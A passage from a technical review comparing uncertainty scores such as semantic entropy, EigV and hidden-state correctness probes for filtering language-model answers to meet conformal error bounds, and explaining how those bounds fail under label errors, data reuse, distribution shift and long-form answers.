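| Qwen2.5 7B | 49% | 89% | 61% |
| OpenChat 3.5 (7B) | 72% | 95% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 96% | 43% |
| Vicuna 13B | 65% | 93% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72% | 100% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | over 99.9% | 100% | 66% |

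On TriviaQA, power at the 5% target ranged from 27% to almost 100%, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 70B returned nearly every answer, and about 4.7% of them were wrong, so it would have met the target without a good score or even a filter. Qwen2.5 3B could return everything only at a 20% target, so its unfiltered error rate was between 15% and 20%. If that error rate was 17%, meeting a 5% target required a threshold that accepted right answers at 3.9 times the rate of wrong ones.

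Accuracy does not explain every row. Vicuna 7B kept slightly more right answers than Qwen2.5 3B at a 10% error target, but it had no usable threshold at 5%, where Qwen2.5 3B still kept 27%. The likely cause is that too many of Vicuna's wrong answers shared the lowest entropy with its right ones, so no threshold could bring its error rate below a floor somewhere between 5% and 10%.

A model's power on one dataset is also a poor predictor of its power on another. Vicuna 13B kept 65% of its right answers on TriviaQA but only 5% on CommonsenseQA. Llama 3.1 70B was far ahead on TriviaQA but slightly behind Qwen2.5 14B and OpenChat on CommonsenseQA. The score changed along with the dataset, so we can't tell how much each contributed to these differences, but a developer moving to a new task faces both changes at once.

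The TriviaQA figures probably make all the models look better than they are, because the correctness criterion is lenient. Qwen2.5 3B was right more than 80% of the time under the similarity rule. Phillips and colleagues, who used a language model to mark the answers, found that Llama 3.2 3B was right on 64% of their TriviaQA questions and Qwen3 4B on 52%. These are different models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the similarity rule counts many wrong answers as correct. A stricter criterion would lower the measured accuracy and therefore the power of any score.

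### EigV against semantic entropy

The *COIN* paper's appendix compares the power of several scores under the same rule. On TriviaQA, it tests semantic entropy, EigV, Deg and Ecc, each computed from ten samples per question, and EigV has the best power overall across the error targets. The paper then compares *COIN* with conformal alignment, using EigV as the score for both. At the 11% target on Llama 3.1 8B, *COIN* kept 56% of the right answers and conformal alignment kept 35%.

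The zero-power rule is less of a worry here than in the comparison of bounds, because it probably favours semantic entropy, and EigV still came out ahead. Semantic entropy has few distinct values, so it often has to stay well below the target because the next value up would exceed it. As a result, fewer of its splits exceed the target.

The LEC preprint has more detailed figures for one model, Llama 3.1 70B. Wang and colleagues scored the model's TriviaQA answers with semantic entropy and EigV, computing each score from 5, 10, 15 or 20 samples per question. They kept the questions, the criterion and the threshold rule the same.

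| Score | Samples | AUROC | Power at 2% | Power at 3% | Power at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.801 | 75.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.825 | 86.7% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| Semantic entropy | 20 | 0.840 | 89.3% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| EigV | 5 | 0.867 | 93.6% | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| EigV | 10 | 0.882 | 94.1% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| EigV | 20 | 0.887 | 94.4% | 98.3% | 99.7% |

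At each of these targets, EigV kept more answers with five samples than semantic entropy did with 20, so a developer could use EigV and cut sampling by three quarters. At a 2% target and ten samples each, EigV kept 7.5 percentage points more of the right answers, or about 285 more in a test half of 4,000 questions. At a 5% target, both scores kept at least 99.8% of the right answers, because few answers had to be filtered out to meet it.

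Ties explain part of the difference. With five samples, discrete semantic entropy has only seven possible values, so a developer has at most seven thresholds to choose from. EigV uses graded similarities, which give many more possible thresholds. At the 2% target, discrete semantic entropy's error rate on the test questions averaged 1.57%, well below the limit, compared with 1.98% for EigV.

Going from five samples to ten raised semantic entropy's power by 11 points at a 2% error target but by only one point at 4%. This is consistent with the *COIN* paper, which found that semantic entropy had the same power on TriviaQA with five samples as with ten, at much looser targets. A finding that five samples are enough may therefore not hold at a stricter target.

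This evidence is uneven. The 70B figures come from one accurate model on one dataset. The *COIN* comparison covers more models but used the lenient similarity rule. EigV scores the question rather than the particular answer returned, so any new comparison should include the answer-level version of Deg.

### Word weights and option probabilities

Lin and Dong compared two scores on each of two datasets under their A-CRC-QA rule at a 15% target. On CoQA, they compared semantic entropy with *word-sequence entropy*, which gives more weight to the words and sampled answers that matter most to the meaning. Switching from semantic entropy to word-sequence entropy raised AUROC from 0.691 to 0.735 and power from 49% to 53% for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen2.5 7B, it raised AUROC from 0.724 to 0.762 and power from 56% to 60%.

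On the multiple-choice questions of MedMCQA, predictive entropy over the four options kept 82% of Llama's right answers, while 1 minus the probability of the top option kept 76%. For Qwen, the figures were 87% and 83%. One would expect the reverse if the top option's probability were the true chance of being right, because no other score computed from the same four numbers could then rank the answers better. Entropy can do better when the probabilities are distorted and how the model divided the remaining probability among the other options gives extra information about whether the answer is right.

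The published numbers are inconsistent. For Qwen on MedMCQA, a threshold at the median accepted 50.0% of the answers, and 17.4% of those were wrong, so 8.7% of all questions got a wrong answer. The Clopper–Pearson threshold accepted 54.9% of the answers, and 11.6% of those were wrong, so only 6.4% of all questions got a wrong answer. Both thresholds used the same scores on the same splits. Raising the threshold only adds answers, so the number of wrong answers cannot fall.

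The CoQA results have a similar problem. For Qwen, A-CRC-QA's coverage was 49.8%, only 0.2 points from the median threshold's, but its error rate was 14.1%, compared with 15.6% for the median threshold. Such a small difference in coverage can't explain the difference in error rate. Until someone repeats the experiment, the four comparisons are at most a reason to include word-sequence entropy and option entropy among the candidates.

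### Semantic entropy against a correctness probe

Agreement scores and probes can fail on different questions, so comparing them is more interesting than comparing two agreement scores. Phillips and colleagues made this comparison on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets: TriviaQA, the biomedical questions of BioASQ, and MedicalQA, which contains multiple-choice exam questions rewritten as open-ended ones. They drew 1,000 questions from each dataset and used 700 for training, 150 for setting thresholds and 150 for testing.

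For each question, the model wrote one answer at temperature 0.1 and ten at temperature 1. A judge model marked the low-temperature answer, and the researchers computed discrete semantic entropy from the other ten. The correctness probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The researchers also trained a semantic entropy probe at the same position. To combine two scores, they fitted another logistic regression with both as inputs.

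The table gives the AUROC for each model and dataset. The last column is for a method that combines two probes and uses no sampled answers once they are trained.

| Dataset | Model | Right without a filter | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Probe and semantic entropy | Probe and semantic entropy probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.836 |
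| TriviaQA | Qwen3 4B | 52% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.894 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.776 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral 8B | 72% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.788 |
| BioASQ | Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 | 0.693 |
| BioASQ | Qwen3 4B | 40% | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 | 0.707 |
| BioASQ | Gemma 3 4B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 | 0.753 |
| BioASQ | Ministral 8B | 50% | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
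| MedicalQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 22% | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 | 0.654 |
| MedicalQA | Qwen3 4B | 23% | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 | 0.680 |
| MedicalQA | Gemma 3 4B | 17% | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 | 0.749 |
| MedicalQA | Ministral 8B | 23% | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 | 0.565 |

Semantic entropy was a better single score than the correctness probe in eight of the twelve cases and tied with it in one. The probe was better for Qwen on TriviaQA and MedicalQA and for Gemma on MedicalQA. The better score therefore depends on the model, even with the same questions. With only 150 test questions per case, the standard deviation of each AUROC is between 0.02 and 0.06, so many of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

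Many of Qwen's answers on TriviaQA tied at almost zero entropy, which explains its result there. The probe gave these answers a wide range of scores and often scored the wrong ones higher. Across the four models on TriviaQA, the rank correlation between semantic entropy and the probe was between 0.34 and 0.54, low enough for each to add information to the other.

#### When the combination helped

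Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining entropy with the probe generally improves on entropy alone. This is clearly true for the entropy scores that take less compute. On TriviaQA, adding the probe raised the average AUROC of the length-normalised log-probability from 0.646 to 0.806, although the probe alone already reached 0.801. It raised the average AUROC of the semantic entropy probe from 0.745 to 0.824.

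The evidence is weaker for semantic entropy itself. The combination had a higher AUROC in five of the twelve cases and a lower one in seven. Average AUROC rose from 0.826 to 0.839 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.761 to 0.744 on BioASQ and from 0.702 to 0.691 on MedicalQA. The paper calls MedicalQA the clearest exception, but AUROC also fell on BioASQ.

The combination does better on the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, which gives more weight to confident errors. This measure improved in seven of the twelve cases. Both measures improved for Qwen on all three datasets, and neither improved for Llama on any of them. A second signal that helps one model may therefore not help another of similar size.

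Ministral on BioASQ is the most useful example of AUROC and excess area favoring different scores. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC, 0.811 against 0.791, but the combination had the smaller excess area, 0.114 against 0.132. The entropy scores had a risk floor that kept them from reducing the error rate to 15% at a useful coverage. Adding the probe lowered that floor, so the combination was the better choice for a 10% or 15% error target despite its lower AUROC.

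#### Why a combination can be worse than one of its parts

A well-fitted combination should not do much worse than its better input, because the regression can give the weaker input a weight near zero. But for Ministral on MedicalQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.772, the probe 0.569 and the combination only 0.628. The regression must have relied heavily on the probe, even though the probe was barely better than chance on new questions.

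One possible explanation is that Phillips and colleagues fitted the probe and the combination on the same 700 questions. A probe that reads thousands of numbers per question can fit 700 training answers much better than it predicts new ones, so the scores used to fit the second regression overstated the probe's reliability. The researchers acknowledge the problem but call the bias mild and say that strong regularisation reduces it. The Ministral result suggests that the bias was sometimes large.

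A developer can avoid it by splitting the training questions into, say, five parts. For each part, a probe trained on the other four predicts whether the answers are right. The combination is then trained on predictions for questions that the probe making them was not trained on, and the system uses a final probe trained on all five parts. This takes five extra fits of a small classifier and no additional marked answers.

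How the scores are combined matters less. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network made little difference on TriviaQA and BioASQ. On MedicalQA, the logistic regression did better in all 12 comparisons, and it is the safer choice with a few hundred training questions.

#### Hard questions and a misleading measure

On MedicalQA, the models were right only 17% to 23% of the time, so there were few right answers for any score to identify. If a model is right on 22% of questions, even a loose target of 30% errors among accepted answers requires a threshold that accepts right answers at 8.3 times the rate of wrong ones. A 5% target requires 67 times the rate. Phillips and colleagues add that the probe is harder to calibrate when accuracy is low.

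Their results on this dataset also depend on how they count abstention. They set a threshold for each target error rate from 5% to 30% and averaged the gap between the target and the error rate on test questions, which they call *target calibration error*. If the system accepted no answers, it had no error rate, so they used the model's unfiltered error rate instead. For Gemma on MedicalQA, the probe and every combination had a target calibration error of 0.657. A system that abstained at every target would get about the same result, because the unfiltered error rate was 0.827 and the average target was about 0.17.

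Semantic entropy had a smaller error there, 0.519, because its threshold let some answers through, but those answers were wrong far more often than the targets allowed. A system with a stated error limit of 10% and an actual error rate of 60% can do damage, whereas a system that returns no answers is useless but harmless. Developers should report coverage and missed targets separately and not choose a score by a measure that combines the two.

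### What a second signal changes

The effect of a combination on tied answers is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the regression has learned

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(−2 + 1.5H + 3u))),

where H is semantic entropy and u is the probe's estimate that the answer is wrong. The weights are illustrative. Three answers might score as follows:

| Answer | Semantic entropy | Probe's estimate | Combined score |
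|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.38 |

Semantic entropy alone gives A and B the same score and ranks both ahead of C. The combined score ranks A first, then C, then B, so a threshold of 0.40 returns A and C and withholds B. If B is a wrong answer that the model repeats every time, the combined score lets the system avoid an error that a threshold on entropy alone could exclude only by rejecting A as well.

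A system can also require an answer to pass a threshold on each of the two scores, an option in *SGen*, instead of combining them in a weighted sum. This would also reject B, but it might reject C as well, because a good probe score could no longer make up for high entropy.

The two-probe combination takes less computation than semantic entropy, which needed ten extra answers per question. Both probes use the prompt, so the system can abstain before it writes anything. On TriviaQA, the combination's average AUROC of 0.824 was almost the same as semantic entropy's 0.826, but it did worse on BioASQ (0.732 against 0.761) and MedicalQA (0.662 against 0.702).

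The probes also had favourable conditions in this test, because the researchers trained and tested them on questions from the same dataset. Kossen and colleagues found that correctness probes lose more accuracy than semantic entropy probes on unfamiliar datasets. A developer whose users ask unpredictable questions should therefore expect the correctness probe to perform worse than it does in the table.

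### Which results carry over to newer models

AUROC is the main published evidence for many scores, including the Calibrated Entropy Score, Semantic Energy and the Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy. Most results on stated confidence also rely mainly on AUROC. Phillips and colleagues also report the area under the risk-coverage curve. Only the COIN, LEC and A-CRC-QA papers compare scores by the share of right answers kept at an error target.

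An AUROC gain can raise power a lot or not at all. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the combination raised AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed normal distributions with equal spread, this would raise power at a 5% target from about 20% to about 50%. But many answers have zero entropy, which breaks that assumption. If more than 5% of those answers were wrong, semantic entropy alone might have had no power at this target, and the combination's advantage would be larger than the AUROC figures imply.

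These comparisons also cover a narrow range of language models. Apart from Llama 3.1 70B in the LEC paper, they all have 3 to 14 billion parameters and open weights. The *COIN* and LEC tests capped answers to trivia questions at 32 and 36 tokens, too few for a model to reason at length before answering. Phillips and colleagues warn that larger frontier models may fail in different ways.

A model as accurate as the best one in Freyer and colleagues' medical test, which had an error rate of about 3%, needs a score only for error targets below that rate. At those targets, each remaining error matters and may be one the model repeats consistently. It is an open question whether EigV keeps its advantage there. Sampling from models that reason at length also takes a lot of compute, which makes a score that works with five samples more attractive than one that needs 20.

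### A choice by access, cost, labels and target

A developer can first check whether a filter is necessary by grading a few hundred answers and comparing the model's error rate with the target. If the rate is well below the target, the confidence bound on the error rate may meet the target even with every answer accepted. If the rate is only slightly above the target, a score that takes little compute may be enough. The choice of score matters most when the target is well below the model's error rate, as in Badshah and colleagues' test of a judge model.

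Access then narrows the list. The table gives reasonable starting points, not winners.

| What the system can read | Scores to try first | Extra cost per question | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | EigV and answer-level Deg; stated confidence as a cheap baseline | Five to ten sampled answers, or a few tokens | Wrong answers that the model repeats; many answers with the same stated confidence |
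| Token probabilities, free-form answers | Length-normalised log-probability, token entropy, Calibrated Entropy Score | None | Several wordings of one answer |
| Option probabilities, multiple choice | Top option's probability and predictive entropy | None | Different results for each model |
| Hidden states | Correctness probe combined with a semantic entropy probe | Negligible | Questions unlike the training data |
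| Hidden states, with a budget for samples | Correctness probe combined with EigV or semantic entropy | Five to ten sampled answers | A combination that trusts the probe too much |

None of these tests combined EigV with a correctness probe. The pairing is sensible because EigV had more power than semantic entropy, and the probe can still separate correct from incorrect answers when all samples agree.

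Probes and combinations need more marked answers than the other scores. Phillips and colleagues used 700 for training, in addition to those that set the threshold. A developer with 500 marked answers in total would often do better to use them all to set the threshold, because a small calibration set forces the system to withhold more answers. The exception is a semantic entropy probe, which learns from unmarked sampled answers.

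The comparison should use the developer's own questions. The model answers each question once, and the developer marks the answer right or wrong and computes every candidate score for it. For each score, the developer finds the threshold at which the confidence bound on the error rate meets the target, and counts the correct answers it keeps. AUROC is useful here only for discarding scores close to chance.

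A small difference between two scores may disappear on a different set of questions. To check this, a developer can draw new samples of the same size from the marked questions, with replacement, and repeat the whole comparison on each, including the choice of threshold. If one score does better in 95% of the samples, the difference is probably real for questions of this kind. If it does better in only 55%, the score that needs less computation is the better choice.

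The score that did best may have done so partly by chance, so the guarantee has to account for the choice of score as well as the threshold. The developer can choose the score on one set of marked answers and set the threshold on another. If marked answers are scarce, the developer can use one set for both, with a Bonferroni correction over all combinations of score and threshold, provided that the scores were built on other data.

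The correction requires few extra answers. At a 5% error target and a 5% failure allowance, with 20 thresholds per score, going from one score to four raises the number of error-free accepted answers that a threshold needs from 117 to 144. Testing the extra scores is worth those 27 answers if the scores differ in power as much as they did at strict targets in the tests above.

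## How the error bound fails in use

A confidence bound on the error rate assumes that the answers are marked correctly, that the developer fixed the score before the test, and that users ask questions like those in the calibration set. The calculation can't detect when one of these assumptions fails, so the system's error rate can exceed its target even if the arithmetic is correct.

### Wrong labels

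The bound applies to the error rate as measured by the correctness criterion, which can differ from the true error rate. If the criterion marks 40% of wrong answers as right but never marks a right answer wrong, it catches only 60% of the errors. A measured error rate of 5% then corresponds to a true rate of 8.3%.

Mistakes in the other direction raise the measured rate. If the criterion marks a share s of the wrong answers as wrong, and also a share f of the right ones, then

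true error rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

If grading catches 60% of wrong answers (s) and marks 3% of right answers wrong (f), a measured error rate of 5% means a true rate of 3.5%. Missed errors can let the true error rate exceed the bound, while right answers marked wrong make the system withhold more answers than it has to.

The usual criteria for grading answers can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Sentence similarity may accept an answer with the wrong year, and two-way entailment may reject a correct answer because it is more precise than the reference. A judge model may make the same mistake as the answering model, particularly if both were trained on similar text.

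The criterion can also change which score looks best. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), researchers marked answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in two ways. One used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with its reference, and counted an answer as right above a cut-off of 0.3. The other used GPT-4o mini as a judge. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, the AUROCs were:

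| Score | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore (spread of hidden states across samples) | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |

Effective rank ranked first for both models when answers were marked with ROUGE, and semantic entropy ranked first when the judge marked them. Perplexity's score fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower figure, but the drop is 31% of the original value.

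Answer length probably explains much of the change. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE cut-off, whether or not they were true. Effective rank and EigenScore both rise with length, so they could predict which answers fall below the cut-off without detecting errors.

People also marked 200 of Mistral's answers, which the researchers had chosen so that the two criteria often disagreed. Both criteria marked 96% of the wrong answers as wrong. But only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. On answers like these, the main drawback of either criterion would be that the developer would lose good answers.

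Test sets can also mislead. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on 12 open models. On some widely used test sets, a baseline that used only text similarity detected hallucinations almost perfectly because of how researchers had built the sets. Once the comparison controlled for this, most established methods were near chance, and only two probes on hidden states did consistently better. Developers therefore need to compare scores on answers their own model wrote.

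To find label errors, people can mark a random sample of the accepted calibration answers. The sample should come from accepted answers because the criterion may miss a different share of errors among them than among the rest. If it misses 40%, the developer can lower the measured target from 5% to 3%. For a model that is right 70% of the time, with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.85, power then falls from 64% to 45%, provided that the criterion misses errors equally often at every score. Marking every answer by hand wouldn't avoid this drop, which comes from actually meeting the 5% target, but it would reduce the number of error-free accepted answers the test needs from 99 to 59.

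Badshah and colleagues limit a judge model's mistakes by letting it withhold a verdict when it is unsure. A developer who uses such a judge to mark calibration answers can't drop the unjudged ones, because they are likely to be the difficult ones. Counting them as wrong is safe, but if they make up 4% of the accepted answers, a 5% target leaves room for only 1% of other errors. Having people mark them is better. The limit on the judge's mistakes also applies to all its verdicts together, so a 2% error rate overall could be 4% among accepted answers if those are half of the answers judged.

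### Reused data

Testing several scores on one calibration set raises the same problem as testing several thresholds. Suppose a developer with a failure allowance of 5% tests five scores at one threshold each, and every threshold has a true error rate just above the target. The chance that at least one passes is up to 23% if the results are independent, and up to 25% if they are not.

Dividing the failure allowance among the scores and choosing the score on separate answers make the test stricter by about the same amount in this example. Suppose the developer has 1,000 marked answers, of which 400 fall below the threshold being tested. For a score chosen in advance, a 5% target allows 12 errors among the 400, or 3%. If the developer divides the failure allowance among five scores, each test gets a 1% failure allowance and permits 10 errors, or 2.5%. If the developer instead chooses the score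 on 300 answers and tests its threshold on the other 700, about 280 fall below the threshold and the test permits seven errors, also about 2.5%.

Dividing the allowance by the number of scores doesn't help when the developer has trained a probe on the calibration answers, because training searches through far too many possible scores. With 4,000 activations per answer and only 500 marked answers, a linear probe can usually separate right from wrong perfectly even if the marks are random. The filter would then keep no wrong answers from the calibration set, while its error rate on new questions could be as high as without a filter. The sign of this failure is a large gap between the error rates on the calibration set and on answers not used in training.

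The remedy is to fit the combination of scores on separate data. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* proves that the guarantee holds for any combination whose formula does not depend on the calibration answers. The extra split uses up marked answers, though, and the gain from combining scores may be too small to justify it. In the paper's test on a separate split, combining scores raised AUROC in 23 of 34 cases, but by only 0.004 on average, and it never met a target that no single score could meet. But none of the six scores was a correctness probe, so the test gives little evidence about the effect of adding one.

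### Changed conditions

A threshold applies to the questions, model and settings that produced the calibration answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* tested thresholds on new datasets, for example by setting them on TriviaQA and applying them to NQ-Open. With a 10% target, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. The target was hard to meet because the unfiltered error rate on the new data was between 40% and 84%. A model that is wrong on 80% of questions has to withhold at least 78% of its answers to meet a 10% target, even if its uncertainty score perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

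Milder changes also caused failures. When two datasets were split by date or source document instead of at random, 15 of 25 fixed thresholds missed the target.

#### Updating the threshold

If the system learns whether its returned answers were right, it can adjust the threshold after each question:

new threshold = old threshold + γ(α − e),

where e is 1 if the system returned a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With γ = 0.01 and a 10% target, each returned error lowers the threshold by 0.009, and every other question raises it by 0.001. (The paper prints the same signs for a score on which higher means more reliable. Used that way, the rule would loosen the filter after every error.)

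Updating reduced the misses from 15 to 1 in the 25 cases split by date or source. However, the error rate among returned answers still exceeded the target in 14 of the 16 transfers between datasets. The rule limits only the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, which can be far below the error rate among returned answers when the system often abstains.

A stricter monitor that also used feedback on whether the withheld answers were right met the target in all 16 transfers. On data where the target was achievable, it returned 65% to 97% of answers. This takes extra labour, because a person or an automated checker has to check answers that no user sees. The paper also proves that, under arbitrary change, no procedure that returns any answers can guarantee the target if it gets feedback only on the answers it returns.

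#### Reweighting old answers

Sometimes the mix of questions changes but the model's chance of answering any given question correctly stays the same, which is called *covariate shift*. The developer can then weight each calibration answer by how much more or less common its kind of question has become.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration questions are general and 200 are medical. The system accepts 600 general answers, 12 of them wrong, and 100 medical answers, 10 of them wrong, so its error rate on accepted answers is 22/700, or 3.1%. If half of the users' questions are medical, each general answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each medical answer a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted error rate is 32.5/625, or 5.2%, so the threshold no longer keeps the error rate under 5%.

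The bound now depends heavily on the 100 medical answers, and the weights are usually uncertain. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) required a system to meet both an error target and a minimum coverage after such a shift. In 1,024 synthetic cases, its method certified both in 583 when given the exact weights, but in only eight when it estimated them. None of the certifications was false in either version. On a real shift from SQuAD to NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the method certified no threshold. A developer who relies on estimated weights will therefore probably keep few answers or need new marks.

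#### New models and settings

Reweighting questions can't correct for a change of model, because the new model may answer the same question differently. Changing the sampling temperature also makes the old threshold unreliable, because it shifts the agreement scores.

Checking an old threshold takes fewer graded answers than searching for a new one. The old threshold was fixed before the new data arrived, so the developer can use the whole allowed failure probability on one test. For a 5% error target, 59 accepted answers from the new data are enough if all are correct, about half as many as a search over 20 thresholds needs. Until the check is complete, the system has to abstain or send its answers to a person.

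A sudden change in coverage can be noticed without checking any answers and is a warning, but stable coverage doesn't prove that the error rate is stable. Regularly checking accepted answers helps only if the samples are large enough. Suppose people check 100 accepted answers a week and raise an alarm if they find ten or more errors. With an error rate of 5%, the alarm goes off in about 3% of weeks, but if the rate doubles to 10%, it goes off in only 55% of weeks.

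People can also manipulate scores deliberately. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that the share of answer sets containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74% when other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer.

### Uneven risk

A system can meet its error bound on average and still give many wrong answers to one kind of question. If that kind makes up 10% of accepted answers and has a 32% error rate, while the other 90% have a 2% error rate, the overall error rate is 5%, which meets a 5% bound.

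The developer can find the problem by counting errors separately by subject, language or question type. In a calibration set with 400 accepted answers, the risky group would have about 40, including 13 errors. The developer could easily miss a group with only four accepted answers.

The direct remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. If every group meets the 5% target, the whole system does too. It also stays within the target when the mix of groups changes, as long as the questions within each group stay the same. The developer has to define the groups before looking at the errors, and the system has to identify a question's group before it returns an answer.

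Setting a separate threshold for each group takes many more marked answers. To limit the chance that any of ten groups misses the target to 5%, each group's test is allowed a 0.5% chance and needs 104 accepted answers without an error. That makes 1,040 for all ten groups, compared with 59 for a single test of the whole system. A hard group's threshold may also reject nearly all of its right answers, in which case abstaining on the whole group would lose few more.

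When groups are unclear, a classifier can estimate the kind of question being asked. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this approach on hallucination detection with different mixes of questions. Both the standard and adaptive methods came close to the target share of hallucinations detected, but the standard method's results varied more between mixes.

### Errors that repeated answers don't reveal

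A model that repeats the same wrong answer doesn't break the bound by itself. The marked calibration answers include such errors, so the threshold accounts for them, though they set a minimum error rate that a stricter threshold can't reduce. The bound can fail if these errors become more common in use than in the calibration data, for example because the system starts writing long responses in which one false claim leads to another.

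In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested semantic entropy on this kind of error. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long factual responses, and Claude, with web search, marked each claim as supported or unsupported. An entailment model then checked whether each of 25 other responses to the same prompt supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The claim's score was the entropy over these three outcomes.

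Across all four models, semantic entropy averaged 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. It fell from 0.365 to 0.264 for the smallest model and from 0.255 to 0.167 for the largest. There were almost four times as many later claims as first ones, so a threshold that rejects most first errors could still let many of the later ones through.

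Token entropy rose at the start of the first unsupported claim, then fell by half of that rise within one token. Chakrabarti's explanation is that the model continues fluently from its own false claim as if it were true. Disagreement with a larger model lasted several tokens longer.

The test doesn't show how well semantic entropy separates true claims from false ones, because it compares unsupported claims only with each other. The scoring method may also explain part of the drop. If the model invents a detail that none of the other 25 responses mentions, every response counts as "neither" and the entropy is zero. Later claims may have this problem more often because they may be more specific. Farquhar and colleagues avoided it by asking the model questions about each claim. SelfCheckGPT's prompting version would give such a detail a high score, because no other response supports it.

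Larger models were still more accurate overall. On the same kind of prompts, the fitted share of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start of a response to 72% at the end for Qwen3 0.6B, and from 11% to 28% for Qwen3 32B. The relative increase was greater for the larger model. Because the risk of an unsupported claim varies with its position in the response, a developer can set separate filter thresholds for early and late claims.

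A signal from outside the model, such as a web search or a second model, can catch errors that agreement misses, but it takes more computation. A filter could also withhold the claim that follows a rejected one. In Qwen3 8B's responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the next claim was unsupported 50% of the time after an unsupported claim and 29% of the time after a supported one. Even if the filter identified every unsupported claim correctly, half of the extra claims it withheld would have been supported.

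### Long answers

Marking a whole answer right or wrong doesn't work well when the answer contains many claims. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being false. Only 36% of such biographies contain no false claims. If one false claim makes the whole answer wrong, a filter has to withhold most biographies to meet a low error bound, including the many true claims in them.

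Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split each response into claims, score each claim and remove the least certain ones. They aim to limit how often the remaining text contains any false claim.

To set the threshold, the developer finds the lowest uncertainty score among the false claims in each calibration response. Any threshold below that score removes every false claim from the response. Suppose there are nine calibration responses, and the two lowest of these scores are 0.15 and 0.32. With a 20% target, the standard rule of conformal risk control allows one response to keep a false claim, since (1 + 1)/10 is 20%. The threshold can therefore be from 0.15 to just below 0.32. At 0.30, a new response whose claims score 0.05, 0.12, 0.28, 0.35 and 0.60 keeps the first three.

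The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, and a response whose claims are all removed counts as a success. If 30% of responses are empty, a 10% error target allows about 14% of the remaining responses to contain a false claim.

The target is also much stricter for individual claims than it looks. For biographies with 20 claims each, allowing false claims in at most one response in ten means removing about 90% of the false claims. If scores are normally distributed and the AUROC is 0.85, the filter would also remove 42% of the true claims. About 1% of the remaining claims would be false, whereas a developer who wanted a 5% error rate per claim would not need a filter.

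Wang and colleagues object that claim filtering can remove many accurate and valuable claims and leave the response vague. Filtering can also make the remaining sentences unclear. For example, "The prize made her famous" means little if the filter has removed the sentence that named the prize.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*, try to keep more of each response. They train the claim score for this purpose and relax the guarantee for responses that would otherwise lose too much text. The system keeps more claims, but the promised reliability then differs between responses, and the user must account for this.

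A developer can instead bound the error rate among the claims themselves. False claims tend to occur in runs, so 1,000 claims from 50 responses are not 1,000 independent draws, and the Clopper–Pearson bound does not apply to the pooled claims. The developer can restore independence by checking one randomly chosen accepted claim from each calibration response. A 5% target then requires at least 59 checked claims, if all of them are true. The resulting bound applies to a claim picked at random from a response that has at least one accepted claim.
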